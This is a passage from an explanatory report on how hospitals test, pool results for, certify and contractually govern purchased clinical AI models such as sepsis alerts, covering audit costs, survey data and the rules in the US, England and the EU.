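This suggests a switch-off rule that the hospital can write down before launch. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* recommends suspending a system when required inputs are missing or performance leaves preset limits. The hospital in the example might suspend the alert if the laboratory feed fails, if the share of stays flagged doubles from the 13.5% of the silent run, or if sepsis among unflagged patients stays above 5% for three months. The exact numbers are a matter of judgement, and they matter less than giving somebody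 the authority to act on them. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire their models.

### What one test costs

The Stanford researchers recorded the hours they spent auditing Epic's index in primary care, and both Epic's index and Stanford's own model in cancer and general hospital wards. The work took 145 person-hours in primary care, 88 in the cancer wards and 111 in the general wards, an average of 115, or about three weeks of one person's time. The audits took eight to ten months from start to finish because the staff had other work and the team had to wait for doctors to reply.

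| Task in the primary care audit | Hours |
|---|---|
| Calculating the sample size | 25 |
| Extracting Epic's scores | 1 |
| Ethics approval to link patients with their doctors | 9 |
| Asking doctors for their judgements | 25 |
| Organising chocolates to encourage replies | 26 |
| Doctors' answers and recording them | 9 |
| Processing and analysis | 41 |
| Presenting the results and surveying decision makers | 9 |
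| Total | 145 |

Lu and colleagues estimate that a repeat would take about 75 hours on average, since they would not have to rewrite the code.

The total would probably be higher for a sepsis alert. Stanford needed doctors' judgements because waiting for actual deaths would have taken a year or two. A sepsis test can apply a definition to the records instead, which avoids most of those 60 hours. But both models were already running at Stanford, so the figures leave out input mapping, the silent run and monitoring after launch. The audits were also small, with at most 338 patients for any one model and setting.

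Hospitals limit the total work by testing some tools less thoroughly. Parkview Health in Indiana sorts tools into high, medium and low risk, and gives a scheduling assistant a lighter review than a system that influences diagnosis. Stanford would not run its full assessment on software that transcribes meetings. A sepsis alert would need thorough testing under any such system, by people who know the laboratory codes, the statistics and the wards. In Health Education England's *Local validation*, people interviewed about AI in the National Health Service doubted that every health setting could sustain that effort, and expected clinicians to hesitate to use any tool that added to their work.

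## How many hospitals test the models they buy, and who can help the rest?

Most US hospitals that use predictive models say they test at least some of them on their own data. Fewer say they test most of their models, and hospitals that don't belong to a larger system test the least. These findings come from a yearly survey by the American Hospital Association, which asks the person who knows most about each hospital's information technology.

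Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and colleagues analysed the 2023 survey in *Health Affairs* in January 2025. About 65% of hospitals used AI or predictive models inside their record system, and 79% of those had models from the system's developer, MedTech Dive reported. Among hospitals with models, 61% had checked them for accuracy on their own data and 44% for bias, such as a higher rate of false alarms in some groups of patients. Hospitals were more likely to test if they built their own models, had higher margins or belonged to a health system, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*.

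The federal health technology office has since published figures for 2024. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive models. Of these, 82% had tested at least some of their models for accuracy and 74% had tested some for bias. Most of the apparent jump from the previous year comes from a looser count. The office's 2023 figures for hospitals that had tested all or most of their models were 63% for accuracy and 44% for bias, so Nong and colleagues were probably counting only those hospitals. On that stricter count, the 2024 figures are 71% and 57%, which is still a clear improvement.

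| Hospitals in 2024 | Use predictive models | Users that test all or most for accuracy | Users that test all or most for bias | Users that monitor all or most after launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71% | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Under 100 beds | 59% | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| 100 to 399 beds | 80% | 75% | 61% | 61% |
| 400 beds or more | 96% | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Critical access (very small and remote) | 50% | 59% | 47% | 47% |
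| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 86% | 76% | 62% | 62% |

Belonging to a hospital system matters more than size. The smallest hospitals are 9 percentage points behind the largest on accuracy testing, while independent hospitals are 35 points behind system members, a gap that was 22 points the year before. Multiplying the columns suggests that about 65% of system hospitals use predictive models and test most of them for accuracy, compared with about 15% of independent hospitals.

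In the same 2024 survey, about 47% of hospitals with predictive models tested most or all of them for accuracy and for bias and also monitored them after launch, according to *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025). About 33% did none of the three for most of their models.

The survey probably overstates how much testing happens at each site. It asks about tests on data from "your hospital or health system", so a small hospital can truthfully say yes if its parent tested the model at a flagship hospital in another city. For-profit hospitals reported nearly the same rates for accuracy, bias and monitoring (83%, 83% and 81%), as one would expect if a few head offices had answered for all their hospitals. Respondents also decide for themselves what counts as a test, so checking one month of missed-appointment predictions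 and running a sepsis alert silently for six months could both count. However, the survey may also miss some testing, because 15% of respondents did not know whether their hospital had tested its models for accuracy.

The newest figures cover use but not testing. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports from the 2025 survey that 69% of hospitals used predictive AI and 77% used generative AI, which produces new text such as visit notes. The 69% includes models that run outside the record system. For models inside it, the figure was 57%, down from 71% in 2024. Some of that drop may be because the 2025 analysis counted hospitals that answered "don't know" as non-users, while the 2024 analysis left them out.

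### Could any health system do it?

In October 2024 Robert Califf, then commissioner of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), told a conference that an AI tool needs to be validated in the setting where it will run, and that he did not know of any US health system that could do this. As Southwick (2024) reports in *FDA commissioner talks about AI, drug shortages, and rethinking everything*, Califf argued that what happens to an AI product after it goes on sale matters much more than what happens before. He also said the FDA would probably have to be two or three times larger to monitor everything itself.

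Taken literally, the remark was wrong when he made it. Michigan had published its test of the sepsis alert three years earlier, and Stanford had published its audits of Epic's end-of-life index in 2022. By 2026 researchers had published tests of the second sepsis model at Mass General Brigham, Tufts and the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied. But most of these organisations have research staff, and each study covered one or two models for a limited period.

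Doing this for every tool takes much more work. Hospitals that used AI in 2025 reported about nine uses each, from a list of 16. If each use needed one audit as long as Stanford's average of 115 hours, the total would be about 1,100 hours, or more than half of one person's working year, without counting silent runs and monitoring. A large system could do this much work, but none of the published site studies describes one that does it for every tool. If Califf's claim is taken to cover every tool, he was probably close to right. In the 2024 survey, 53% of model users said they did not do all three kinds of checking for most of their models.

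### What 30 cases can tell a small hospital

More money would only partly help a small hospital, because it would still have few sepsis cases to test a model on. The American Hospital Association's *Closing the Digital Divide* (2026) lists low patient volume, along with a lack of expertise and resources, among the reasons many rural hospitals cannot adapt or maintain outside models.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 encounters in three months, 30 of which involve sepsis. Its AUROC will have a standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance. When non-cases far outnumber cases, the standard error is approximately:

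SE ≈ A × √[(1 − A) / ((1 + A) × n)]

Here A is the AUROC and n is the number of sepsis cases. For an AUROC of 0.87 and 30 cases, this is 0.87 × √(0.13 / 56.1), or about 0.042.

At the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, version 2 had an average AUROC of 0.87, with a standard deviation of 0.046. A fifth hospital could assume 0.87 without running a test and would typically be off by about 0.046. If it relied only on its own test, it would typically be off by about 0.042, which is hardly better.

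It does best by combining the two and giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain:

weight on the local result = 0.046² / (0.046² + 0.042²) ≈ 0.55

If the hospital measured an AUROC of 0.79, its best estimate would be 0.55 × 0.79 + 0.45 × 0.87, or about 0.83. The hospital would then attribute nearly half of the apparent shortfall to chance.

| Sepsis cases in the local test | Standard error | Weight on the local result |
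|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.073 | 29% |
| 30 | 0.042 | 55% |
| 100 | 0.023 | 80% |
| 369 | 0.012 | 94% |

The calculation is rough, since four sites are too few to estimate well how much sites differ. All four had tuned the model on their own records. A remote hospital that has not tuned it has less reason to trust their average, so its own result deserves more weight than the table gives it.

The same 30 cases would leave sensitivity uncertain by about plus or minus 18 percentage points. But some measurements need no sepsis cases. If the alert flags 10% of the 1,000 encounters, the hospital knows its alert rate to within about two percentage points. It can also check that every input reaches the model and measure how long its laboratory takes to return a blood count. No outside body can take these measurements for the hospital, but other hospitals can supply much of the evidence on accuracy.

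### Combining results without combining records

Hospitals can pool their results without sharing patient records. They agree on a definition of sepsis and a score cut-off for alerts, and each runs the same analysis on its own data. Each then sends a coordinator its AUROC, the AUROC's standard error, and its counts of true and false alerts. If ten small hospitals with 30 cases each did this, the standard error of their average AUROC would be about 0.02, half that of one hospital alone. The average would also describe small hospitals, which the published studies mostly do not.

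The statistical part is routine. Patel and colleagues did something similar when they combined published results for Epic's scores. Epic's free testing software could run the common analysis, since it needs only the same two tables from every site. Small hospitals lack a standing group to organise the work. Today researchers and the hospitals' own staff mostly bear the cost, so most results come from large academic centres.

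A small hospital may have nobody to prepare the tables. Sharing helps here too, but only partly. The Stanford researchers estimate that about a third of an audit is work on code that needs doing only once. Each hospital still has to match the model's inputs to its own laboratory codes every time.

### Regional hubs

A hub is a larger institution that lends its analysts to smaller ones nearby. Multi-hospital systems already do this for their own members, which probably explains much of the 35-point gap in the survey. Independent hospitals have fewer options. Richwine and colleagues cite the Health AI Partnership, which has a network of practice sites, as one effort to help organisations use AI responsibly. They also suggest that the federal Rural Health Transformation Program could pay to build AI skills at rural hospitals. That would move the cost from the hospital to the taxpayer, but so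 far the program is only a possible source of funding and does not offer testing.

The main risk is that a hub's overall result barely reflects the model's performance at its smallest members. At Mass General Brigham, the two critical access hospitals contributed 102 of the 5,832 sepsis cases in the test of version 2. If the model had failed completely at both, the group's AUROC of 0.89 would hardly have changed. A hub can guard against this by reporting each hospital's results separately and combining its small members' results with those of similar hospitals elsewhere.

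### Assurance laboratories

In 2023 several of the people behind the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit founded by clinicians, proposed a national network of assurance laboratories. Each laboratory would test vendors' models on records from several hospitals and give buyers the results. Califf supported the coalition's general aims in a March 2024 speech to its members. The coalition's main national programme now assesses hospitals' procedures, not vendors' products. A hospital can still hire an outside firm to check or monitor a tool, but it pays for the work alone.

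If the vendor pays instead, the laboratory depends on the companies whose products it judges and has a reason to be lenient. Publishing the test plan beforehand and every result afterwards, including failures, would reduce this problem, as would charging all buyers a small fee. Neither would eliminate it, because a vendor could still choose among laboratories.

A second objection is that a laboratory cannot reproduce a hospital's own workflow, which is a serious limit for a sepsis alert. The laboratory's records come from places with different testing habits, and it can't test a localised model before the hospital has trained it. But it could test the vendor's original version on far more than 30 cases, before and after the first sign of treatment. That would have exposed the main weakness of version 1, and it would give a small hospital the outside estimate that the calculation above requires.

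### Registries and error reports

Specialty registries collect results from many sites for one field of medicine. Radiology is the furthest along. The American College of Radiology runs Assess-AI, a registry for AI tools, and in December 2026 it announced an accreditation programme that will review how imaging departments govern, deploy and monitor AI. Ten sites will pilot the programme in 2027 (Jeffries, 2026, *ACR launches world's 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*).

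Registries suit radiology because a radiologist usually reads the same scan soon after the AI does, so the two answers can be compared. Sepsis predictions get no such routine check, and hospitals would first have to agree on which patients count as having sepsis. Participating departments have to supply data and staff time, so a registry's results may mainly reflect departments with the resources to join. Publishing results by hospital size and type can correct for some of this if enough small hospitals take part.

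Error reporting costs hospitals less. In August 2026, ECRI, a patient safety organisation, opened its reporting network to AI errors (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). Reports are useful for catching sudden failures, such as a software update that stops an input from arriving, but they are a poor measure of accuracy because staff are unlikely to report an alert that never appeared.

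### The Joint Commission and CHAI

The largest US effort is a partnership between CHAI and the Joint Commission, which sets standards for hospitals and accredits them. They announced the partnership in June 2025 and published guidance that September. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* covers governance, privacy, data security, monitoring, reporting of safety events, bias, and staff training.

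The guidance gives sensible but fairly general advice on testing. Before buying, a hospital should ask the vendor how it tested the tool, how it looked for bias, and whether it will tune or validate the tool on a sample that resembles the hospital's patients. After launch, the hospital should check tools that influence clinical decisions more often than those that handle paperwork. The hospital, the vendor or an outside firm may do the monitoring, and the hospital should settle who will do it when negotiating the contract. The guidance gives no sample sizes or minimum accuracy, and it does not require a silent run.

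CHAI followed with more detailed playbooks, developed with more than 100 healthcare organisations, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. The Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification in June 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* reports that any healthcare organisation may apply, including those the Joint Commission does not accredit. The certificate covers a hospital's governance, data management, monitoring and training, but it does not validate any product. A certified hospital could still run a sepsis alert that ranks patients badly, if its monitoring looked sound to the reviewers.

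That limit partly addresses a complaint about conflicts of interest. CHAI's roughly 3,000 member organisations include technology companies and start-ups, which would be a serious problem if the coalition certified their products. Because the programme assesses hospitals, members are not judging their own tools. They may still influence how demanding the guidance is for vendors, and it mostly lists what hospitals should request, without specifying what vendors must provide.

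Cost is the harder objection. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) argues that complying with the guidance will plausibly require substantial new investment, with continuous monitoring among the most expensive parts, and notes that nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds. (The share is about half among the general hospitals in the federal survey.) The guidance makes some allowance for this by letting hospitals use existing quality and safety committees and scale their checks to each tool's risk. Joint Commission leaders told Olsen (2026), in *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?*, that the certification should work for small rural clinics as well as major systems.

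The first certificate nevertheless went to a large organisation, the New Jersey system Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), in July. The reviewers traced each AI tool much as a hospital inspection would, according to Digital Health Insights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026). URAC, another accreditation body, has a competing programme, which Gaikwad's *Under the Microscope* (2026) describes from the point of view of an organisation that went through it. An independent hospital with 30 sepsis cases a quarter could apply to either, but it would still have to get evidence of the alert's accuracy elsewhere.

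## What do law and contracts now require of the vendor and the hospital?

Where the law in the United States, England and the European Union requires testing, it assigns most of it to the vendor. None of the three has a general rule requiring a hospital to measure a purchased model's accuracy on its own patients before putting it into use. From 28 December 2026, companies that sell federally certified health record software in the United States will no longer have to tell hospitals how they built and tested their predictive tools. Hospitals that want this information will have to get it through their contracts.

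### When a sepsis alert counts as a medical device

In 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, which put it outside the FDA's control. The software has to meet all four of these conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and monitoring equipment.
- It works with medical information about a patient, or with general information such as treatment guidelines.
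- It supports a health professional with recommendations and does not direct the decision.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that nobody relies mainly on the software.

A sepsis alert remains a device under FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's guidance on the exclusion, even if it reads only ordinary laboratory results and vital signs and only prompts a nurse or doctor to consider treatment. The guidance lists as a device any function that analyses a patient's information to detect a life-threatening condition, "such as stroke or sepsis", and raises an alert. FDA reasons that such an alert gives a specific diagnostic output, while the exclusion allows only recommendations, and that it supports urgent decisions, when a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the alert.

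Lawyers disagree about how much the FDA's January 2026 guidance changed. Under the 2022 version, software for urgent decisions failed the condition about recommendations, and critics objected that Congress had written no such limit. The new version moves this limit to the condition about independent review. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the FDA's approach to urgent uses is the same as before, and that it still has not defined "time-critical". National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) notes that some of the old wording remains in its original place, perhaps by oversight. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, agree that moving the wording changes nothing in practice. They find it more significant that the FDA deleted its 2022 statement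 that any risk score for a specific disease was a diagnostic output.

All three commentaries are about the 6 January text. The FDA reissued it on 29 January without the leftover wording in the discussion of recommendations, but at least ten of the examples of regulated devices still cite both conditions for urgent uses. The dispute doesn't affect sepsis alerts, which fail the independent-review condition under every reading.

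The FDA now says it will not enforce device rules against software that offers a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets every other condition. One of its examples is a tool that predicts future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The same tool would still need FDA authorisation if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours. Version 1 of Epic's sepsis model made predictions six hours ahead, so the more lenient treatment of risk scores does not cover it either.

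The FDA's examples do not name Epic's other scores, but they suggest how the agency would treat some of them. The Deterioration Index resembles a tool that reads hourly oxygen and heart rate measurements from the record and warns staff, which the FDA counts as a device. The End-of-Life Care Index resembles a tool that estimates deaths 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, which the FDA would leave alone. The readmission score is harder to place, because the FDA leaves long-range risk estimates alone but regulates software that predicts hospitalisation for heart failure.

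The guidance is not binding, and the FDA chooses whom to pursue. MedCity News' *How Bayesian Health's Sepsis AI Tool Is Decreasing Alerts & Saving Lives* (2026) reports that many AI sepsis tools have run without FDA review, as general decision-support software. Innolitics' *Software Device To Aid In The Prediction Or Diagnosis Of Sepsis* lists only two products in the FDA's category for such tools, the Sepsis ImmunoScore from 2024 and Bayesian Health's alert from April 2026. Epic's widely used model is not listed. A hospital therefore cannot assume the FDA has reviewed the alert it uses.

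### An alert that went through the FDA

The FDA's summary of Bayesian Health's clearance (2026) describes a test on 7,732 encounters at four hospitals. An automated screen ruled out the clearly negative cases, and physicians read the charts of the rest to decide who had sepsis and when it began.

| | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, per encounter | 79.4% (185 of 233) | 74.2–84.6% |
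| Specificity, per encounter | 89.5% (6,715 of 7,499) | 88.8–90.2% |
| PPV, per alert | 11.7% (221 of 1,895) | 10.0–13.2% |

The company had set a target in advance that the lower end of both encounter-level intervals should be above 80%, but sensitivity missed it. The FDA still cleared the product based on all the evidence, after finding it substantially equivalent to the ImmunoScore, which is for patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis. Bayesian's alert covers every adult in the emergency department or admitted to hospital, and about 3% of those in the test had sepsis.

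This is more evidence than Epic's customers had in 2021, and the charts are a better reference than billing codes. But the test counted an alert as correct if it came within the 24 hours surrounding the start of sepsis, which apparently includes alerts that came afterwards. The model's inputs also include medications and orders for specialist consultations. Version 1 of Epic's model did much worse at Michigan once researchers removed the scores that followed treatment orders. The FDA's summary includes no equivalent check, so a hospital that buys the cleared product still has good reason to run one.

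Clearance also gives the vendor continuing duties. Bayesian has to report adverse events, keep a quality system and control changes to the design. It has a plan for monitoring performance after sale and telling users about it. None of this binds the hospital. The duty to review and approve every design change complicates localisation, since retraining the model at each hospital would produce a new design each time. Since 2022 the law has let a manufacturer ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes, which seems the most likely route for a model that hospitals retrain. Suchi Saria, Bayesian's founder, told MedCity News that clearance is only a minimum.

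### The disclosure rule and its repeal

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, runs a separate federal programme that certifies health record software. Certification is legally voluntary but nearly universal, because hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes.

From January 2025, ONC's HTI-1 rule, finalised in December 2023, required developers of certified software to give users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supplied. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these covered who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and patients, its known risks, its training data, how the developer had validated it, how well it performed, and the plan for maintaining and monitoring it. Developers also had to apply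 risk management to the tools. The attributes, often called a model card, would have filled many of the gaps that Lu and colleagues found in Epic's documents in 2021. But HTI-1 never required anyone to test a tool at the hospital that used it.

ONC proposed to drop both requirements in December 2025. It published the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), known as HTI-5, on 26 October 2026. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, reports that ONC removed 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, down from the 34 it had proposed to remove. The final rule still removes the model card, and both duties end on 28 December.

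The agency gave four main reasons, which the California Department of Justice (2026) set out and disputed in a letter opposing the proposal:

| ONC's reason | California's reply |
|---|---|
| Clinicians lack the time or training to use the cards, and no public evidence showed that anyone had opened one | Providers told the state's investigators that they need clear information from vendors |
| The expected benefits had not appeared | ONC cited no evidence beyond the absence of studies |
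| Other technology companies selling similar tools had no such duty | Nearly all general hospitals use certified software, so the programme sets a standard for the whole industry |
| Removing the burden would promote innovation | Trusted tools spread faster, and hospitals inherit the work that vendors drop |

ONC is probably right that few nurses read a model card during a shift, but this is a weak argument for repeal because the committees that choose and review a hospital's software have more use for the card than nurses do. According to *Nonalgorithmic*, some public comments made this point, and a large majority of comments on the model card opposed removing it. The lack of studies is also weak evidence for repeal, since the duty had been in force for less than a year when ONC proposed to end it.

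California's evidence does not show that the cards gave hospitals the information they lacked. Its attorney general began asking hospitals about their decision tools in August 2022, before the cards existed. Many hospitals said they relied on the vendor's word that a tool was ethical and unbiased, and that proprietary secrecy kept them from seeing how it worked. The letter does not give the number of hospitals that reported each problem. It also cites a survey in which about 90% of some 150 CHAI members rated AI transparency as important, but that rating does not show whether they read the cards.

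ONC also argued in the final rule that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. This is reasonable in principle for a sepsis alert, which the FDA regards as a device, but the FDA has not reviewed most sepsis alerts.

Nonalgorithmic says that the federal minimum for many tools outside FDA review will now be the nondiscrimination rule alone. That is nearly right, but a vendor that wants to stay outside device regulation still has a reason to disclose. The FDA recommends that such software come with a plain description of its data and validation results, detailed enough for a professional to judge how it may perform on local patients. This recommendation is not binding, and it does not cover alerts for urgent conditions, which count as devices no matter how much the vendor discloses.

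The EHR Association (2026), which represents record-software companies, welcomed HTI-5 in general terms. The Department of Health and Human Services estimates savings of $1.55 billion from all the criteria the rule removes or revises, so the figure does not show what the model cards alone cost.

### The duty not to discriminate

One federal duty does fall on the hospital. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars healthcare providers that receive federal money from discriminating against patients, and a 2024 regulation applies this to decision-support tools. A hospital must make reasonable efforts to find out which of its tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one that does. It cannot pass this duty to the vendor, although the vendor knows the inputs. California argues that hospitals will find it much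 harder to comply without the model cards.

Version 1 of Epic's sepsis model used demographic data, so a hospital running it would probably have to include it in this exercise. But checking inputs will not identify every biased tool. The California letter describes a 2019 study in *Science* of an algorithm that selected patients for extra care. The algorithm used past healthcare costs, which are not on the regulation's list of characteristics, as a proxy for medical need. Black patients tended to have lower costs because they had less access to care, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were.

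An algorithm at the University of California, San Francisco predicted which patients would miss appointments, so that clinics could double-book their slots. Poor and marginalised patients were double-booked more often. California's attorney general has advised that this kind of double-booking could break state law. To find such effects, a hospital has to compare results between groups of its own patients, as the subgroup check in a silent run does. The regulation does not specify how much checking is "reasonable".

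### A state that sets the checking schedule

Utah has taken a more direct approach with an AI that prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that a state-approved pilot of Nolla Health's AI began on 5 October. The AI can prescribe from a short list of products that patients apply to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

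Here a government has fixed in advance how much human checking a system needs and when the checking may ease. No federal rule does this for a sepsis alert. If the physician finds no errors in 100 independent decisions, the true error rate could still be about 3%, by a rule of thumb that divides 3 by the number of cases. After 500 decisions without an error, it could be 0.6%. That may be tolerable for acne cream, but the same schedule would reveal little about a sepsis alert, because 100 patients might include only three with sepsis. The review would also miss patients the alert never flagged.

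### Who pays when a model fails

Suppose an alert fails to go off, staff notice the sepsis late, and the patient dies. In the United States, the family would usually sue the doctors and the hospital for negligence. They could also sue the vendor over a defective product, but American courts have often treated software as a service, to which the strict rules on defective products do not apply. The vendor can also argue that the clinician made the decision. FDA clearance through the route Bayesian used generally does not block such claims under state law.

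The contract between vendor and hospital then decides who finally pays, mainly through three kinds of clause. A limitation of liability caps what the vendor owes, often at about a year's fees. A disclaimer of warranties states that the vendor doesn't promise any particular accuracy. An indemnity or hold-harmless clause commits one side to cover the other's losses, and in a contract drafted by the vendor, the hospital may have to cover the vendor's.

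For example, a hospital pays $200,000 a year for an alert, and the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees. If the hospital settles with a family for $3 million, the vendor owes at most $200,000, and the hospital and its insurers pay at least $2.8 million. If the family had also sued the vendor, a hold-harmless clause in the vendor's favour could have left the hospital paying the vendor's liability to the family too. The cap does not bind the family, who never signed the contract.

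These terms put much of the loss on the hospital, which knows less than the vendor about how the model works. The hospital does choose the threshold and decide who responds to alerts, which is an argument for the terms, but a poor one when the vendor's accuracy figures were wrong. State consumer law offers some protection in that case. In September 2024, the Texas attorney general settled with a healthcare AI company accused of making false claims to providers about its products.

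A hospital is probably legally safer if it tests the model locally and records what it did about the result. If it finds that its alert misses two-thirds of cases and keeps relying on it, the finding becomes evidence against the hospital, which could lead a cautious legal department to avoid testing. But a hospital that never tested is also exposed to liability, because a court may ask what a careful hospital would have done, and guidance such as the Joint Commission's makes monitoring look increasingly normal.

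### Terms a hospital can ask for

With the federal duty gone, Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into purchase agreements and to ask for them again at every model update. Earlier experience with Epic's models suggests several further terms:

- the score log, input list and notice of model changes that a local test depends on
- a way to return to the previous version after an update
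- a silent run before payments begin, with a right to cancel if the results fall short of an agreed level
- permission to publish the results of local tests
- no cap on the vendor's liability for false statements about performance, and no duty on the hospital to cover the vendor's own faults
- a statement of who monitors the model after launch and who pays for it

The right to cancel is more realistic than guaranteed accuracy, because results vary too much between hospitals for a sensible vendor to promise a figure. The clause also has to state how accuracy is measured. For example, a hospital might specify the positive predictive value at the threshold that catches 60% of Sepsis-3 cases, using only scores from before the first treatment order.

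Hospitals have some legal protection if they publish their findings. Under a 2020 federal rule, developers of certified record software may not stop customers from discussing matters such as usability, security and their experience with the product, though developers may protect their intellectual property. HTI-5 amends several other conditions on developers but not this one. It is less clear whether every accuracy study counts as a user's experience, and companies outside the certification programme have no such duty, so a contract clause that expressly permits publication is worth having.

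The hospitals that most need these terms are the least able to get them, because vendors know that an independent hospital won't change its entire record system over one alert. HTI-1 gave a 25-bed hospital the same information as Mass General Brigham without any bargaining. Some vendors may go on supplying cards voluntarily, since CHAI had its own version in use at 36 health systems in 2025.

Medicare's experience shows that a buyer can find problems by checking its vendors. In its six-state pilot, companies use AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic, citing records obtained by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, reports that Medicare sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors in the first three months for problems such as late decisions and apparently wrong denials. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests and 84% were approved after human review,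 a difference Medicare could measure because both decisions had been kept.

### England

England has two clinical safety standards for health software. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that deploys the product. Both are mandatory information standards for the health service, and neither is specific to AI. NHS England has had both under review, so a buyer should check which version applies.

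The two standards require much the same documents. Each party appoints a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician, and keeps a log of hazards, their causes and the measures that control them. Each then explains in a safety case report why the remaining risk is acceptable. For a sepsis alert, the manufacturer's log might list "model gives a low score when the blood count is missing". The hospital would use that log to write its own, adding hazards that only it can see, such as a night shift with nobody free to respond.

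Of the rules in these three jurisdictions, DCB0160 comes closest to a general legal duty on the hospital to examine a product in its own setting. But the duty is to manage risk, and a hospital could in principle complete the paperwork without calculating the model's sensitivity. The MHRA's guidance does cover accuracy, and it calls local validation essential, but it treats this as best practice rather than a legal requirement. A safety officer could reasonably refuse to sign a DCB0160 report that had no local figures behind it, so in practice the standard may lead hospitals to do the validation that the guidance recommends.

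### The European Union

The EU's AI Act calls the vendor the "provider" and the hospital the "deployer". Its strictest rules short of a ban apply to "high-risk" systems. These include systems that triage emergency patients and AI medical devices that need an independent assessment before sale. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs such an assessment.

The provider must run a risk management system, use suitable training and test data, document the model, state its accuracy in the instructions, pass a conformity assessment, and monitor the product after sale. The data must reflect the system's intended geographical and functional setting. This rule should discourage a vendor from training on data from three American health systems and selling across Europe without further tests, but it does not require a test at each hospital.

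The deployer must follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor how it works, keep its logs for at least six months, and report serious incidents. If the hospital controls the input data, it must also ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. This duty comes close to local validation, because a hospital would have to check its laboratory codes and missing values. But it covers only the model's inputs, so a hospital could meet it without comparing any scores with outcomes.

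Localising a model can make a hospital its provider under the EU AI Act, because a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. Changes that the original provider planned for in its conformity assessment do not count as substantial modifications. A European hospital should therefore get written confirmation that the vendor's assessment covers retraining on local records.

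These duties do not yet apply. In 2026, the EU postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as emergency triage, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Commission has also proposed changes to the medical device rules that would remove much of the Act's direct effect on devices, so the hospital's duties could still change.

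A new EU law on defective products applies sooner, to products sold from 9 December 2026, and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured patient can claim from the manufacturer without proving negligence, and the manufacturer cannot exclude that liability by contract. If the manufacturer refuses to disclose relevant evidence, a court can presume that the product was defective. A vendor in Europe will therefore find it harder than one in America to leave the hospital to cover patients' losses.

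### Who must do what

| Rule | Vendor | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| US medical device law | Obtain FDA authorisation for a sepsis alert, report adverse events, control design changes (many alerts have never had FDA review) | No duty to test |
| US certification of record software | Until 28 December 2026, disclose 31 attributes and manage risks; neither afterwards | No duty to test |
| US nondiscrimination rule | No direct duty | Make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use protected characteristics and reduce the risk of bias |
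| Utah prescribing pilot | Operate under physician checks that ease after 100 and 500 patients | Not involved |
| England | Meet device rules; complete a safety case under DCB0129 | Complete a safety case under DCB0160; local validation is advised but not required by law |
| EU AI Act, for medical devices from 2 August 2028 | Manage risks, test, document, pass a conformity assessment, monitor after sale | Follow instructions, oversee, check input data, monitor, keep logs, report incidents |

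## Should the vendor, the hospital or an independent body carry the duty?

The three should share the duty. The vendor can best test whatever stays the same across buyers, and the hospital can best test whatever changes. An independent body helps most where the vendor and the hospital both want a good result. This division works only if every task has a named owner, and many tasks currently have none.

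Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, uses the term "accountability vacuum" for cases where nobody has clearly assigned the duties of buying, validating, monitoring and correcting a clinical AI system, or where the people who hold those duties don't carry them out. Laws may still apply in such cases. One of Agyei's examples is Epic's first sepsis model. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a 2026 review of hospital AI, describes a study in which it remained unclear who was responsible for 12 missed cases of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Muoio (2026), in *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*, reports that the American Medical Association (AMA) published its view of which party should answer for what in October 2026.

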